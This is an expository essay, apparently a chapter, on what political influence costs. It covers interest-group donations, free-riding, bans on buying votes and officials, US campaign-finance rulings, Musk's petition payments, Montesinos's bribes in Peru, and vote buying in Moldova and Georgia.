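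Like a super PAC, the group can threaten many candidates with the same reserve. *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, describes an extreme case in which the race is so close that both candidates support the group because each fears it will back the other, and the group gives neither anything.

The theory predicts that groups that want a narrow favour, such as sugar producers, will give to only one side in each race, usually a candidate who is far ahead. Groups that care who wins, such as unions or the gun lobby, should concentrate on close races. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in House elections from 1984 to 1990. They treated a PAC as nonpartisan if neither party received more than about three-quarters of its money. These PACs often gave to candidates of both parties, but very rarely to two candidates running against each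 other.

Giving only to the likely winner counts against older theories in which interest groups pay both candidates to adopt their policy. It is weaker evidence that groups influence candidates by threatening to spend against them, because a company that just wants a meeting with the next member of Congress would also give only to the likely winner. Unspent money leaves no record, so researchers need other evidence that candidates feared it.

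Changes in contribution limits might provide some evidence on whether interest groups gain influence through threats to spend. Chamon and Kaplan predict that a stricter limit always weakens a group's influence, because it caps what the group can threaten to spend, but that it can increase actual donations, because the group then has to pay for support it used to get by threatening. A theory in which donors simply buy influence gives no reason to expect donations to rise when the limit falls. Super PACs loosened the limits, making the possible threat almost unlimited, yet visible spending rose. That does not refute the model, which implies only that influence and donations can move in opposite directions. Some of the rise may have come from people who care who wins, and some from groups that had to carry out threats occasionally to keep them credible.

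### Leaving it to others

Companies may spend too little on politics because each hopes that the others will pay, which economists call free-riding. Suppose 50 equal companies would share a subsidy worth $1 billion, and $1 million of lobbying would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. The lobbying is worth $10 million to the industry but only $200,000 to each company, so no company will pay for it alone.

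Free-riding should be mildest where one company keeps the whole gain from a law, and should worsen as more companies benefit. Industries with a few large companies should therefore spend a larger share of what they stand to gain or lose than industries with thousands of small ones. California's vote on taxing billionaires roughly fits this. Most of the people affected faced bills of more than $50 million each. Opponents spent $378 million, about 1 percent of the revenue if the tax had raised $40 billion. That share is far above what American crop producers spent in 2000.

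Free-riding does not fully explain why defence contractors spend so little on politics. A company that wins a contract to build a fighter keeps the profit, so it has little reason to leave the lobbying to its competitors. Yet the industry's donations were only about 0.1 percent of its likely profits. Free-riding can help explain this low spending only for benefits that contractors share, such as a larger defence budget.

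Free-riding affects the other side too, and often more. Fifty sugar producers can coordinate more easily than 250 million consumers. When consumers free-ride much more than producers do, the producers spend little and still win, as in the example with the $1 million opponent.

### What donation records miss

Comparisons between donations and government budgets leave out most of what companies spend on politics. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs. According to Hamrick, groups that don't have to disclose their donors also spent at least $1.47 billion on the 2026 federal elections, more than in all of 2024.

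Companies can also make payments that do not look political, such as a salary to a former official or a gift to a charity in the district of a legislator they want to please. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared the giving of corporate foundations with the committee assignments of the members of Congress whose districts benefited. They estimated that about 6 percent of corporate charity is politically motivated, an amount two and a half times what companies give through PACs.

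Hidden spending is unlikely to explain the whole paradox. If the defence industry's lobbying was ten times its donations, and its political charity two and a half times, its total spending would be 13.5 times the recorded donations, or about $180 million. The benchmark of $6.7 billion is still almost 40 times larger. Any remaining hidden payments would have to be enormous to close that gap, and a company would find it hard to hide them from its own auditors. However, some influence costs nothing extra. A government may treat a large employer well because it fears losing the jobs, and nobody records that as political spending.

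### Ten times the money

In the sugar industry's bargain of 1985, $192,000 brought a subsidy worth $5 billion. Spending ten times as much would not have brought $50 billion, because the industry already had the votes it needed. Winning over the remaining 146 opponents at $3,000 each would have cost another $438,000 and left the subsidy the same size.

Dividing the benefit by the cost gives the average return, but a donor deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. In the contest between the sugar industry and its weak opponent, the industry spends about $1 million for a 99.9 percent chance of winning $1 billion. Spending ten times as much would raise its chance to 99.99 percent. The extra $9 million would add only about $900,000 in expected winnings, although the first $1 million returned an average of about $1,000 per dollar. Spending has diminishing returns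 even when the sides are equal. With r = 1, a player who matches a rival's spending wins half the time, and one who spends ten times as much wins 91 percent of the time.

If the industry asked for a subsidy ten times as large, each American would pay more than $40 a year instead of $4, food manufacturers would fight it much harder, and newspapers would have a better story. Members who had voted for the old subsidy because nobody at home minded would now have to consider the risk of losing their seats. The $3,000 bought a vote that a member did not much mind giving, and a PAC may not be able to buy other votes with any sum it could pay.

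Competition also makes influence more expensive. When only one industry is giving, a legislator has little to compare its offer with. Once a second industry bids for the opposite vote, the first has to spend more to get the same result. In the contest model, adding an equal rival raises spending from 0.1 percent of the prize to 50 percent. Both AI networks faced this kind of competition in the primary that Alex Bores lost.

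## What is money forbidden to buy, and do the prohibitions hold?

Some kinds of power cannot legally be bought. An American who wants a senator's vote may donate to the senator's campaign and hire a lobbyist, but may not pay the senator for the vote. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer used the term "blocked exchange" for a sale that law or custom forbids, and tried to explain what such prohibitions are for.

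Walzer argued that a society should distribute each kind of good according to what that good means to its members. Medical care might go to those who need it and prizes to those who deserve them, while money buys commodities. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, explains that Walzer worried less about people having far more of one good than about their using it to get all the others. A man who owns most of the yachts does little harm to anyone's standing as a citizen, but if his money also buys him a judgeship and an acquittal, it has become tyrannical. Walzer adds in *The Free Market and Morality* that money would be harmless if it bought only things like rare books and gourmet dinners.

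*Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of Michael Walzer's book, gives his list of blocked exchanges, meaning things that money may not buy. Those that concern power include votes, officials' decisions, political offices, verdicts in criminal trials, and exemptions from military service and jury duty. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union openly let drafted men buy their way out of service for $300, and riots broke out in New York. Congress abolished the fee for most men the next year, though they could still hire substitutes.

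### Objections to Walzer

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, objected that Americans lack the shared understandings Walzer relied on. He wrote that wealth influences politics mainly by buying television time and hardly at all by buying votes. Some Americans regard heavy campaign spending as a way of buying office, while others think that limiting it would violate free speech and property rights. Americans disagree about what elections mean, so appealing to that meaning cannot settle whether to limit spending.

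Dworkin thought that justice should be "our critic not our mirror". Walzer replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that nobody can distribute goods without first understanding what they mean to the people concerned. This seems right for votes, whose sale almost everyone condemns, but it helps less with television advertisements. Shared understandings can also favour a sale. When French kings sold judgeships, both buyers and sellers treated the posts as property, so Walzer's theory gives little reason to object.

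Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argued that Walzer was wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money, and that something else explains why certain payments are wrong. Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, suggests that fairness may matter more than whether a sale degrades the thing sold. A cash present may be tasteless, but that is hardly a reason to ban it, whereas a lobbyist who buys political influence gains an advantage over other citizens. Fairness seems the better explanation where power is concerned, because a bribed judge wrongs the other side regardless of what anyone thinks a verdict means.

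Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, pointed out that the same people could come out ahead in every sphere without making any forbidden exchanges. He also doubted Walzer's hope that ordinary people could keep money within its proper limits without much help from the state. In practice, officials have to enforce those limits. Their decisions are also on Walzer's list of things money should not buy, and a rich person who cannot buy a forbidden good may try to bribe the official who enforces the ban.

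### Should votes be for sale?

A few philosophers would legalise the sale of votes. In *Vote Markets* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), Christopher Freiman argues that a sale benefits both sides, since the seller prefers the money and the buyer prefers the vote. The law already lets people vote selfishly or foolishly, so he sees little reason to stop them from selling their votes. He adds that a market would reflect how strongly people care. If 51 percent of voters slightly prefer one candidate and 49 percent strongly prefer the other, the 49 percent could buy enough votes to win. Freiman also sees little difference between promising voters $1,000 each in subsidies, which is legal, and handing them $1,000. But a subsidy usually reaches everyone who qualifies, including people who voted against the candidate.

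The argument about strength of feeling faces a further problem. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, modelled a market in which people trade votes before a yes-or-no decision. If any votes are traded, one person decides the outcome, and voters on the whole do worse than under simple majority rule. A likely reason is that holding 40 percent of the votes guarantees nothing, so a serious buyer seeks a majority. In a real market, that buyer would probably be rich as well as strongly interested in the outcome.

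Satz objects that in a vote market the poor would sell their votes to the rich. Freiman replies that the state could cap how many votes a person buys, just as it can cap campaign spending. In *Against Vote Markets*, Archer and Wilson (2014) answer that the ban on selling votes may be part of what makes the other limits work. Even if the state gave everyone the same sum to buy votes, poorer people would feel more pressure to sell. Archer and Wilson also think that some political inequality is acceptable for the sake of free speech, but that a vote market protects nothing of comparable value.

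*Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth* (Archer, Engelen and Ivanković, 2017) examines a market that the philosopher James Stacey Taylor designed to avoid Satz's objection, though he does not favour vote markets himself. The price of a vote depends on the seller's wealth. It is $1 for someone with $10,000, $50 for someone with $500,000 and $10,000 for someone with $100 million. Buyers must buy votes in packages that match each wealth group's share of the population. In a society of 30 poor, 60 middle-class and 10 rich people, a package contains three poor votes, six middle-class votes and one rich vote, and costs $10,303.

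A buyer who adds five packages to their own vote gets a majority of 51 for $51,515. That is about 0.05 percent of a rich voter's wealth but five times everything a poor voter owns, so the rich are still the likely buyers, as Taylor recognised. Archer and colleagues conclude that restrictions tight enough to solve this problem would also prevent most of the trades meant to make the market worthwhile.

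### How secrecy spoils a purchase

Even if selling votes were legal, a market would require buyers to know how sellers voted. For much of the nineteenth century, American parties printed their own ballots, often on coloured paper, and anyone at the polling place could see which one a voter used. Between 1888 and 1892, most states switched to a single official ballot that listed all the candidates and that voters marked in private. A seller could then take a party's money and vote for its opponent without being found out.

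Suppose a vote that a party would not otherwise have had is worth $50 to it. If the party can watch people vote, it can afford up to $50 for each such vote. If it cannot watch, and only one seller in ten votes differently because of the payment, it can afford only $5 per seller.

Ballot secrecy protects against vote buying and coercion only if it is compulsory. If voters could choose to prove how they had voted, buyers would pay only those who did, and employers could demand proof from their workers. Postal voting and phone cameras weaken this protection, and many American states now let voters photograph their ballots.

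Under a secret ballot, parties can still pay people to stay home, because their agents can see who goes to the polls, though not how each person votes. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), by Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser, found that New York State newspapers reported such payments more often after the secret ballot arrived.

Parties also used to pay for political support with government jobs, and party bosses like the one Weber described took a cut of the salaries. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs, so the people who got those jobs didn't owe them to a party. Later presidents extended the requirement to nearly half of federal jobs by 1900.

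American presidents still choose ambassadors, and those of both parties have chosen large donors. Gordon Sondland, a hotel owner, gave $1 million to Donald Trump's first inauguration and became ambassador to the European Union. Selling the post would have been a crime, but a donation followed by an appointment does not prove a sale.

### Did these reforms make campaigns cheaper?

Presidential campaign spending fell sharply relative to national income after the 1890s. Ansolabehere and colleagues point to early campaign finance laws, the secret ballot and civil service reform. The secret ballot alone does not fit the timing very well, because most states had it by 1892, but spending was still high in 1896 and collapsed only after 1900.

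Election spending was high in both the 1880s and 1896. Businesses gave heavily to William McKinley in 1896 because his opponent, William Jennings Bryan, wanted to abandon a strict gold standard. That may make 1896 a special case, but it does not explain the earlier spending.

Campaigns after 1900 also had fewer voters to win over. Turnout fell from about 79 percent in 1896 to 59 percent in 1912, partly because southern states stopped most black people and many poor white people from voting. Many northern states became safe for one party, so campaigns had less reason to spend money there. In 1907 Congress banned corporate donations to federal campaigns. The spending figures from before 1912 are also less reliable, because historians reconstructed them.

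Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because so many happened within about 25 years and there is only one national series of figures. The reports from New York are better evidence that the secret ballot hindered vote buying, because they describe what the parties were paying for.

### What American law forbids

The secret ballot protects voters from people who would buy their votes, but members of Congress vote in public, so anyone who pays for a member's vote can check how the member voted. The United States therefore relies on criminal law and contribution limits to stop people from buying officials.

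| What the buyer wants | What federal law forbids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Paying people to register or vote when a federal office is on the ballot | Paying canvassers and driving people to the polls |
| An official's decision | Giving the official something of value in exchange for it | Lobbying, and donating without a bargain |
| A federal candidate's gratitude | Giving the candidate more than $3,500 per election | Giving any amount to a super PAC |
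| Influence from abroad | Spending on candidates at any level by foreigners who are not permanent residents | Lobbying, usually after registering as a foreign agent |

The ban on foreign money is the strictest of these limits on campaign finance. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two foreigners living legally in New York on temporary visas wanted to support candidates, and one of them wanted to print and hand out leaflets. A federal court ruled against them, reasoning that a country may exclude foreigners from democratic self-government, and the Supreme Court affirmed. But the FEC decided in 2021 that the federal ban does not cover state ballot measures, and several states have since passed their own bans.

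### What the courts removed

Congress passed much stricter limits in 1974. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court kept the limits on contributions, because a large gift to a candidate might be payment for a favour. It struck down the limits on spending, which it treated as speech. The Court also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively stronger voice. Congress therefore cannot limit campaign spending simply to stop the rich from dominating politics, which was Walzer's reason for wanting limits.

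In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban corporations from independent political spending, reasoning that such spending does not corrupt politicians because it is not arranged with the candidate. *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the ruling that made super PACs possible, applied the same reasoning to donors, holding that a gift to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt anyone either. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Supreme Court removed the limit of $123,200 over two years on one donor's total giving to federal candidates and parties.

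The Court has also narrowed the law of bribery. Bob McDonnell, a governor of Virginia, and his wife accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts, including a Rolex watch, from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his company's tobacco-based supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. In 2016 the Court unanimously threw out his conviction, holding that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". Donors in Kalla and Broockman's experiment got meetings with more senior people. Under this ruling, even explicitly paying for such a meeting would not by itself be bribery under the main federal statute.

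*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned James Snyder, the mayor of Portage, Indiana. After the city bought about $1.1 million of garbage trucks from a local dealer, the dealer paid him $13,000, which he said was for consulting. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the federal law used to convict him covers bribes, which the parties agree on before the official act, but not rewards they arrange afterwards. State and local laws may still forbid such rewards, and a separate federal law forbids federal officials from accepting them.

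The justices had reason to be cautious, because politicians arrange meetings for constituents every day and a vague law would let a prosecutor treat many of these meetings as crimes. A broad ban on rewards might also cover a family that gives a teacher a gift card at the end of the year. But a contractor and a mayor who have dealt with each other before may not need to agree on a payment in advance. The mayor can award the contract and trust the contractor to pay afterward.

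### Half a million dollars for one candidate

Most recently, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates, for example by paying for an advertisement that a candidate's campaign has made. The Court ruled 6–3 on 30 June in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026). The 2026 limits for a national party committee were at most $130,600 for a House candidate and ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate, depending on the state. The plaintiffs included JD Vance, who had sued as a Senate candidate and was vice president by the time of the ruling. The Trump administration agreed with the plaintiffs, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the law.

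Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of it. Influence, access or gratitude that a donor gains does not count as corruption. The government argued in earlier cases that without the limits, donors could use parties to get round the $3,500 cap on gifts to candidates. Kavanaugh answered that other laws already deal with this. If a donor tells a party to spend a gift on a particular candidate, the gift counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive and spend. He added that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and that no evidence had emerged of corruption through this route.

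Justice Elena Kagan's dissent describes how a donor could get round the limit without giving any instructions. A candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and the party's 50 state committees. A donor can then write one cheque for:

$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300

The first amount is the legal maximum for the candidate, for the primary and general elections combined. The second is the maximum for the national party, and the third is the maximum for all the state parties together. The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, and many have done so within a day or two. The national party may now spend the money on the candidate's advertisements, rent or catering. If it does, the candidate benefits from almost 80 times the $7,000 that the donor could give directly.

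Kagan thought this would bring back the deals that the 1974 law was meant to stop. Her example was the dairy industry's promise of $2 million to President Nixon's campaign. Nixon's aides required this promise before announcing higher milk subsidies. Disclosure would reveal the size of such a gift, but not what the politician had promised in return.

Kagan's argument about evasion is more convincing than the majority's. The majority mainly answers that the party decides how to use the money, but a party has a strong incentive to spend it on the candidate who raised it. The evidence from the states is only partly reassuring, because secret deals are hard to detect and, after *McDonnell*, fewer of them count as bribery.

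The majority also argued that the limits had weakened parties relative to outside groups. In the 2024 elections, PACs of all kinds raised more than $15.7 billion and parties raised $2.7 billion. Kagan replied that the courts had caused much of this imbalance by allowing super PACs.

The ruling makes little difference to how much someone like Musk can spend, since he could already give any amount to a super PAC. It matters more for donors who can afford half a million dollars. A hundred of them could put $55 million behind one candidate if the party spent it all on that candidate, compared with $700,000 in direct gifts. The money may also buy more, because parties can do their coordinated spending "at preferential rates", according to a Republican memo quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*. The memo advises campaigns to let the party pay for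 things like polling and data.

### Canada's caps

In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court upheld caps on election advertising by people and groups other than parties and candidates. The majority held that Parliament could stop the wealthy from drowning out other voices, a reason for limits that the American court rejected. The dissenters objected that the national cap, then C$150,000, would not pay for even one full-page advertisement in the country's main newspapers.

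By the 2019 election the caps were about C$512,000 nationwide and C$4,400 in any one district. An individual could give a party at most C$1,600 a year, and companies and unions could give nothing. Candidates could put no more than C$5,000 into their own campaigns, so Bloomberg could not have paid for his presidential campaign under such rules.

Canada enforces its limits. In 2015 a court sentenced Dean Del Mastro, a former member of Parliament, to a month in jail for breaking them in his 2008 campaign. But the federal caps on outside groups cover only the official campaign and, for elections with a fixed date, the couple of months before it. Ontario tried to limit such groups for a full year before its elections, but the Supreme Court struck down that law 5–4 in 2025, partly because it treated political parties more generously. A rich Canadian can therefore still spend freely most of the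 time between elections.

### Musk's petition

In October 2024, Elon Musk's America PAC offered $47 to anyone who got a registered voter in a swing state to sign a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. It later raised the payment to $100 in Pennsylvania and paid signers there as well. Musk then announced that a different signer would receive $1 million each day until the election.

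Federal law forbids paying people to register or to vote. Musk's defenders said he was paying for signatures, which is legal. Critics replied that only registered voters could sign, so the offer rewarded people for registering. Their argument is strongest for people who registered in order to qualify. Most of those eligible had registered long before, and some states' registration deadlines had passed when Musk announced the million-dollar prizes.

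The Justice Department warned the PAC that the prizes might be illegal, but it brought no charges before the election. Philadelphia's district attorney sued, calling the scheme an unlawful lottery. Musk had announced that the winners would be chosen at random, but his side said in court that the PAC had instead picked them to be its spokespeople. The day before the election, the judge ruled that the payments could continue.

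In Wisconsin in 2025, Musk came closer to breaking the ban on paying people to vote. He posted that he would give two people $1 million each in appreciation for voting in the state's Supreme Court election. He soon deleted the post and said the money would go to spokespeople for another petition. The state's attorney general went to court to stop him but failed, and Musk handed over the cheques two days before the election.

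Musk could not learn from either scheme how anyone had voted. But the petitions gave his PAC the contact details of registered voters who probably agreed with him, and a campaign can legally pay for such details.

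## What does political power cost where institutions are weak?

People who pay bribes seldom keep records, so what it costs to bribe a judge or a legislator is usually known only through rumour. Peru is an exception because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the country's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, made the people he bribed sign receipts and filmed many of them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, videos and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

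| Whom Montesinos paid | Usual payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Owners of the main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

Montesinos was spending about $3.5 million a month on bribes, or $42 million a year, which was less than 0.1 percent of Peru's national income. Senior judges got two or three times their salaries, though the total for judges is partly a guess because there are no figures for 26 of those who reportedly took bribes. Some legislators bargained. Montesinos described offering one $5,000 a month, hearing that the man would spend that in a week, and agreeing to $20,000.

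### Why television cost most

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more votes for a majority. There were 69 opposition legislators, and if one asked too much, Montesinos could try another. He paid 12 to change parties and five more to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. Because he had two more defectors than he needed, no single defector could demand more money by threatening to end the majority. Judges were cheap for similar reasons. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case, and in the lower courts he could often steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge.

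But he needed the owner of every widely watched television channel to keep quiet, because any one channel could expose him to the whole country. Each owner could therefore demand a share of what their collective silence was worth to him.

McMillan and Zoido also think that more was at stake with television. Citizens can bring down a government that breaks the rules, but protesting alone is dangerous and useless, so each needs to know that others are angry too. A national broadcast informs people and also lets them know that everyone else has seen it. In the paper's notation, V(M, J) is what control is worth to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for judges. The argument is that

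V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

Friendly judges add to the value of friendly television, but without television they are worth nothing to him.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The way the regime fell is better evidence for this than the bribe prices, which are weak evidence on their own because a price also depends on how easily the seller can refuse. By 1997, 73 percent of Peru's judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them, so a judge may have accepted a small bribe even for an important ruling.

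### State money and state threats

Montesinos's money came from his position in government, not from a private fortune. By 2000 his agency had a secret budget of about $1.5 million a month, and he could spend $1.1 million of it without explaining how. The interior ministry and the armed forces gave him roughly another $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash. He also skimmed money from state contracts and collected from his partners in arms deals.

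Much of what he offered was something no private person could sell. He arranged court rulings, tax relief and government advertising for people who cooperated. He also controlled military promotions, and McMillan and Zoido report that by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts.

Baruch Ivcher, who owned most of Channel 2, lost control of it after he refused to cooperate. He later said that he had turned down $19 million for a veto over the channel's news. In 1997 the channel reported that agents had tortured colleagues for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The government stripped Ivcher, who was born abroad, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who sided with Montesinos. These shareholders later signed a contract for $500,000 a month.

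If a billionaire's $19 million offer had failed, the billionaire could only have raised it. The people who accepted the prices in the table were dealing with someone who could also ruin them, so a private buyer would probably have had to pay much more.

Courts would not enforce contracts for bribes, so Montesinos paid monthly to give people a reason to stay loyal. The videos gave him a further hold over them but also incriminated him. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played journalists a leaked video of Montesinos paying another legislator, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers, showed it repeatedly. Montesinos had never bribed Channel N. He thought little of its owner, the newspaper *El Comercio*, because so few people read it, and the family behind the paper may have valued its reputation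 too highly to take a bribe. The bribed channels then showed the video too, despite his threats. Within ten weeks Fujimori had fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

Businesses that had relied on Montesinos lost their protector. In one video he assures the owner of Lucchetti, a Chilean pasta company, of a favourable judgment in a dispute over a factory in Lima. In 2001, after the regime fell, the city council revoked the factory's licence.

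### Paying voters directly

Candidates in many poorer countries hand out cash before elections, although a secret ballot prevents them from checking how recipients vote. Vicente (2014) studied the practice in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, during the July 2006 presidential election in *Is Vote Buying Effective?* Green's brief on the experiment, also titled *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, reports that 64 percent of people in Vicente's survey there said they had witnessed vote buying in their area.

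The electoral commission sponsored a campaign against vote buying in 40 randomly chosen census areas, with 10,000 leaflets explaining that the practice was illegal. Vicente surveyed people before and after the election, both in those areas and in others without the campaign. The campaign reduced the influence of money on how people voted. It also lowered turnout and helped the incumbent.

Vicente infers that vote buying normally raises turnout and helps challengers more than incumbents. This makes sense, since a buyer can see who comes to the polls, and an incumbent can offer public jobs and projects while a challenger may have only cash. But the inference is indirect, because he randomised the leaflets, not the payments.

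A similar campaign in Uganda had the opposite effects. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that incumbents lost votes and turnout rose. Voters no longer felt that taking a candidate's money obliged them to vote for him, and challengers began campaigning and buying votes in places that incumbents had dominated. Who gains from vote buying seems to depend on who was already paying the most.

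### Ilan Shor's network

Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman living in Russia, has tried to buy votes on a national scale. In 2023 a Moldovan court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison over the theft of $1 billion from the country's banks. On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in a presidential election and a referendum on whether to write the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. Police said that in September and October Shor had sent $39 million to the accounts of about 138,000 Moldovans, according to RFE/RL's *Moldovan Police Accuse Pro-Russian Oligarch Of $39M Vote-Buying Scheme*. The accounts were at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank, and DW (2024) reports that people could access the money through its app.

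Shor denies wrongdoing, and Russia denies interfering. Moldova's prime minister later estimated that Russia had spent far more, nearly €200 million, on buying votes in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*.

The police figures come to about $280 per recipient. President Maia Sandu said the network had tried to buy 300,000 votes, about a fifth of those cast, which would make the price $130 per vote. The American estimates of $380 to $2,800 per vote are not directly comparable, because they count only votes that spending changed, and many of the Moldovans who took Shor's money may have opposed EU membership anyway.

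Much of the money also seems to have gone to the people running the scheme. ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), a report by the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, gives the authorities' figures for the network: 130 leaders, nearly 2,000 poll workers, more than 50,000 activists, and more than 80,000 other people who received between 800 and 1,500 lei, or roughly €40 to €80. If 80,000 people each got the highest amount once, they received about €6 million, a sixth of the $39 million.

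In a video, Shor promised his recruits a bonus of 5,000 lei, about €260, if most people in the region where they worked voted against the referendum. Local results are public, so he could tell whether to pay without seeing anyone's ballot. But each recruit could free-ride on the others' work.

The referendum passed by about 11,000 votes, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Russia attempted to steal Moldovan election, referendum, and what comes next* (2024), although polls had suggested clear support. It would have failed if about 5,500 more people had switched from yes to no. The payments may well have taken tens of thousands of votes from the yes side, but polls can also be wrong, and nobody has measured the effect. Sandu won the presidential runoff two weeks later with 55 percent.

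Moldova then toughened its penalties for electoral corruption. Observers still found extensive vote buying before the September 2025 parliamentary election, but ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026) reports that police action deterred some of it. Sandu's party won 50.2 percent of the vote and kept its majority. However, the authorities disqualified two parties over alleged illegal funding in the last two days of the campaign, which left them little chance to appeal. BISI's *Beyond External Interference* criticises the government for excluding opponents. The power to remove parties for taking illegal money can stop someone like Shor, but a worse government could use it against honest rivals.

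Shor's clearest success was in Gagauzia, an autonomous region of little more than 100,000 people. Evghenia Guțul, a little-known candidate he backed, became governor there in 2023. Two years later a court sentenced her to seven years in prison for channelling illegal money to his party.

Șor has also tried to control opposing politicians. In November 2026 prosecutors sent a case to court accusing him of secretly funding a pro-European party with more than $452,000, according to Tribuna's *Ilan Șor* (2026). A court had already sentenced a member of parliament to 12 years for helping to recruit the party's leader. But enforcement is patchy. Calmis's *Șor și cei 40 de complici* found that at least 17 of 40 accomplices who stood trial had left the country before they were convicted.

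Much of the money may never have been Shor's. In *Как Илан Шор стал незаменимым человеком для Кремля*, Шоларь (2026) reports evidence that some of it came from companies connected to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. A Russian state bank also handled the payments, so Shor looks more like a contractor for a foreign government than a rich man buying political power for himself.

### Billionaires who run for office

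In *Billionaire Politicians*, Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts found that 242 of the 2,072 people they studied from the Forbes list of billionaires, or 11.7 percent, had sought or held public office. The share was about 5 percent in democracies and 29 percent in autocracies.

Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80 percent, while self-funded candidates for the US Congress usually lose. This may be partly because billionaires can wait for a race they expect to win, and many own newspapers or television channels that help them. The 198 elections also include repeat wins by the same people, so they are not independent tests of what money can do.

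China accounts for 116 of the 242 billionaire politicians. Its billionaires sit in national assemblies that mostly approve what the Communist Party has already decided, so their seats give them useful contacts but little say over policy. The published figures imply that the rate in other autocracies is roughly 20 percent, still far above the rate in democracies.

Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that rich people in autocracies enter politics largely to protect their fortunes, partly by showing loyalty to the ruler. In democracies they can rely on courts for protection and on donations and lobbyists for influence. If so, the high rate at which rich people enter politics in autocracies is better evidence of how insecure wealth is there than of how much power it brings.

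### Georgia and Moldova

Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russian banking and metals. Forbes estimated it at $6.4 billion in 2012, when Georgia's economy produced about $16 billion a year. To be as rich relative to the US economy, an American would need about $12 trillion, roughly 14 times Musk's fortune.

Ivanishvili set up a coalition called Georgian Dream to challenge President Mikheil Saakashvili. The government cancelled his citizenship and fined him tens of millions of dollars. Two weeks before the October 2012 election, television channels, including one Ivanishvili's family owned, broadcast footage of guards abusing prisoners. Georgian Dream won by 55 percent to 40. Ivanishvili's money kept the opposition going under pressure that might have stopped a poorer party, but he also benefited from the prison scandal and from Saakashvili's willingness to accept defeat.

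Ivanishvili served as prime minister for a year, then left office but kept his influence. His successor, Irakli Garibashvili, had worked for his companies, and a later interior minister had managed his security. In October 2024 Georgian Dream claimed 54 percent of the vote in an election that the opposition called rigged. The government then suspended talks on joining the EU, and the United States sanctioned Ivanishvili. He still dominated Georgian politics at the start of 2026. That January a court sentenced Garibashvili to five years in prison for money laundering, after a plea deal.

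Vlad Plahotniuc never became prime minister of Moldova, because the president refused to nominate him in 2016. He controlled the country through the Democratic Party, several of the main television channels, and allies among prosecutors and judges. His party won only 19 of 101 seats in 2014, but defectors from other parties had roughly doubled that number by 2018.

In the 2019 election Plahotniuc's Democrats won 30 seats. That June their pro-European and pro-Russian opponents formed a government together. The Constitutional Court ruled the new government invalid, and for a week Moldova had two governments. The EU, the United States and Russia all supported the new one. The Democrats gave up power, and Plahotniuc left the country. Greek police arrested him in 2025, and Greece extradited him to Moldova that September. In early 2026 he was on trial there over the bank theft for which the courts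 had already convicted Shor. He denies the charges.

Ivanishvili's party had won its own majorities, whereas Plahotniuc depended on defectors from other parties. Legislators who join a party because it is powerful have little reason to stay once it looks weak.

### When can wealth capture a state?

State capture occurs when private interests control public institutions and shape the rules in their own favor. A small economy makes this easier because one fortune can match a large part of government spending. But a small country with independent courts can still punish its richest people. Before the crash of 2008, Iceland's bankers ran banks with assets of around ten times the country's annual output, and its courts later sent several of them to prison.

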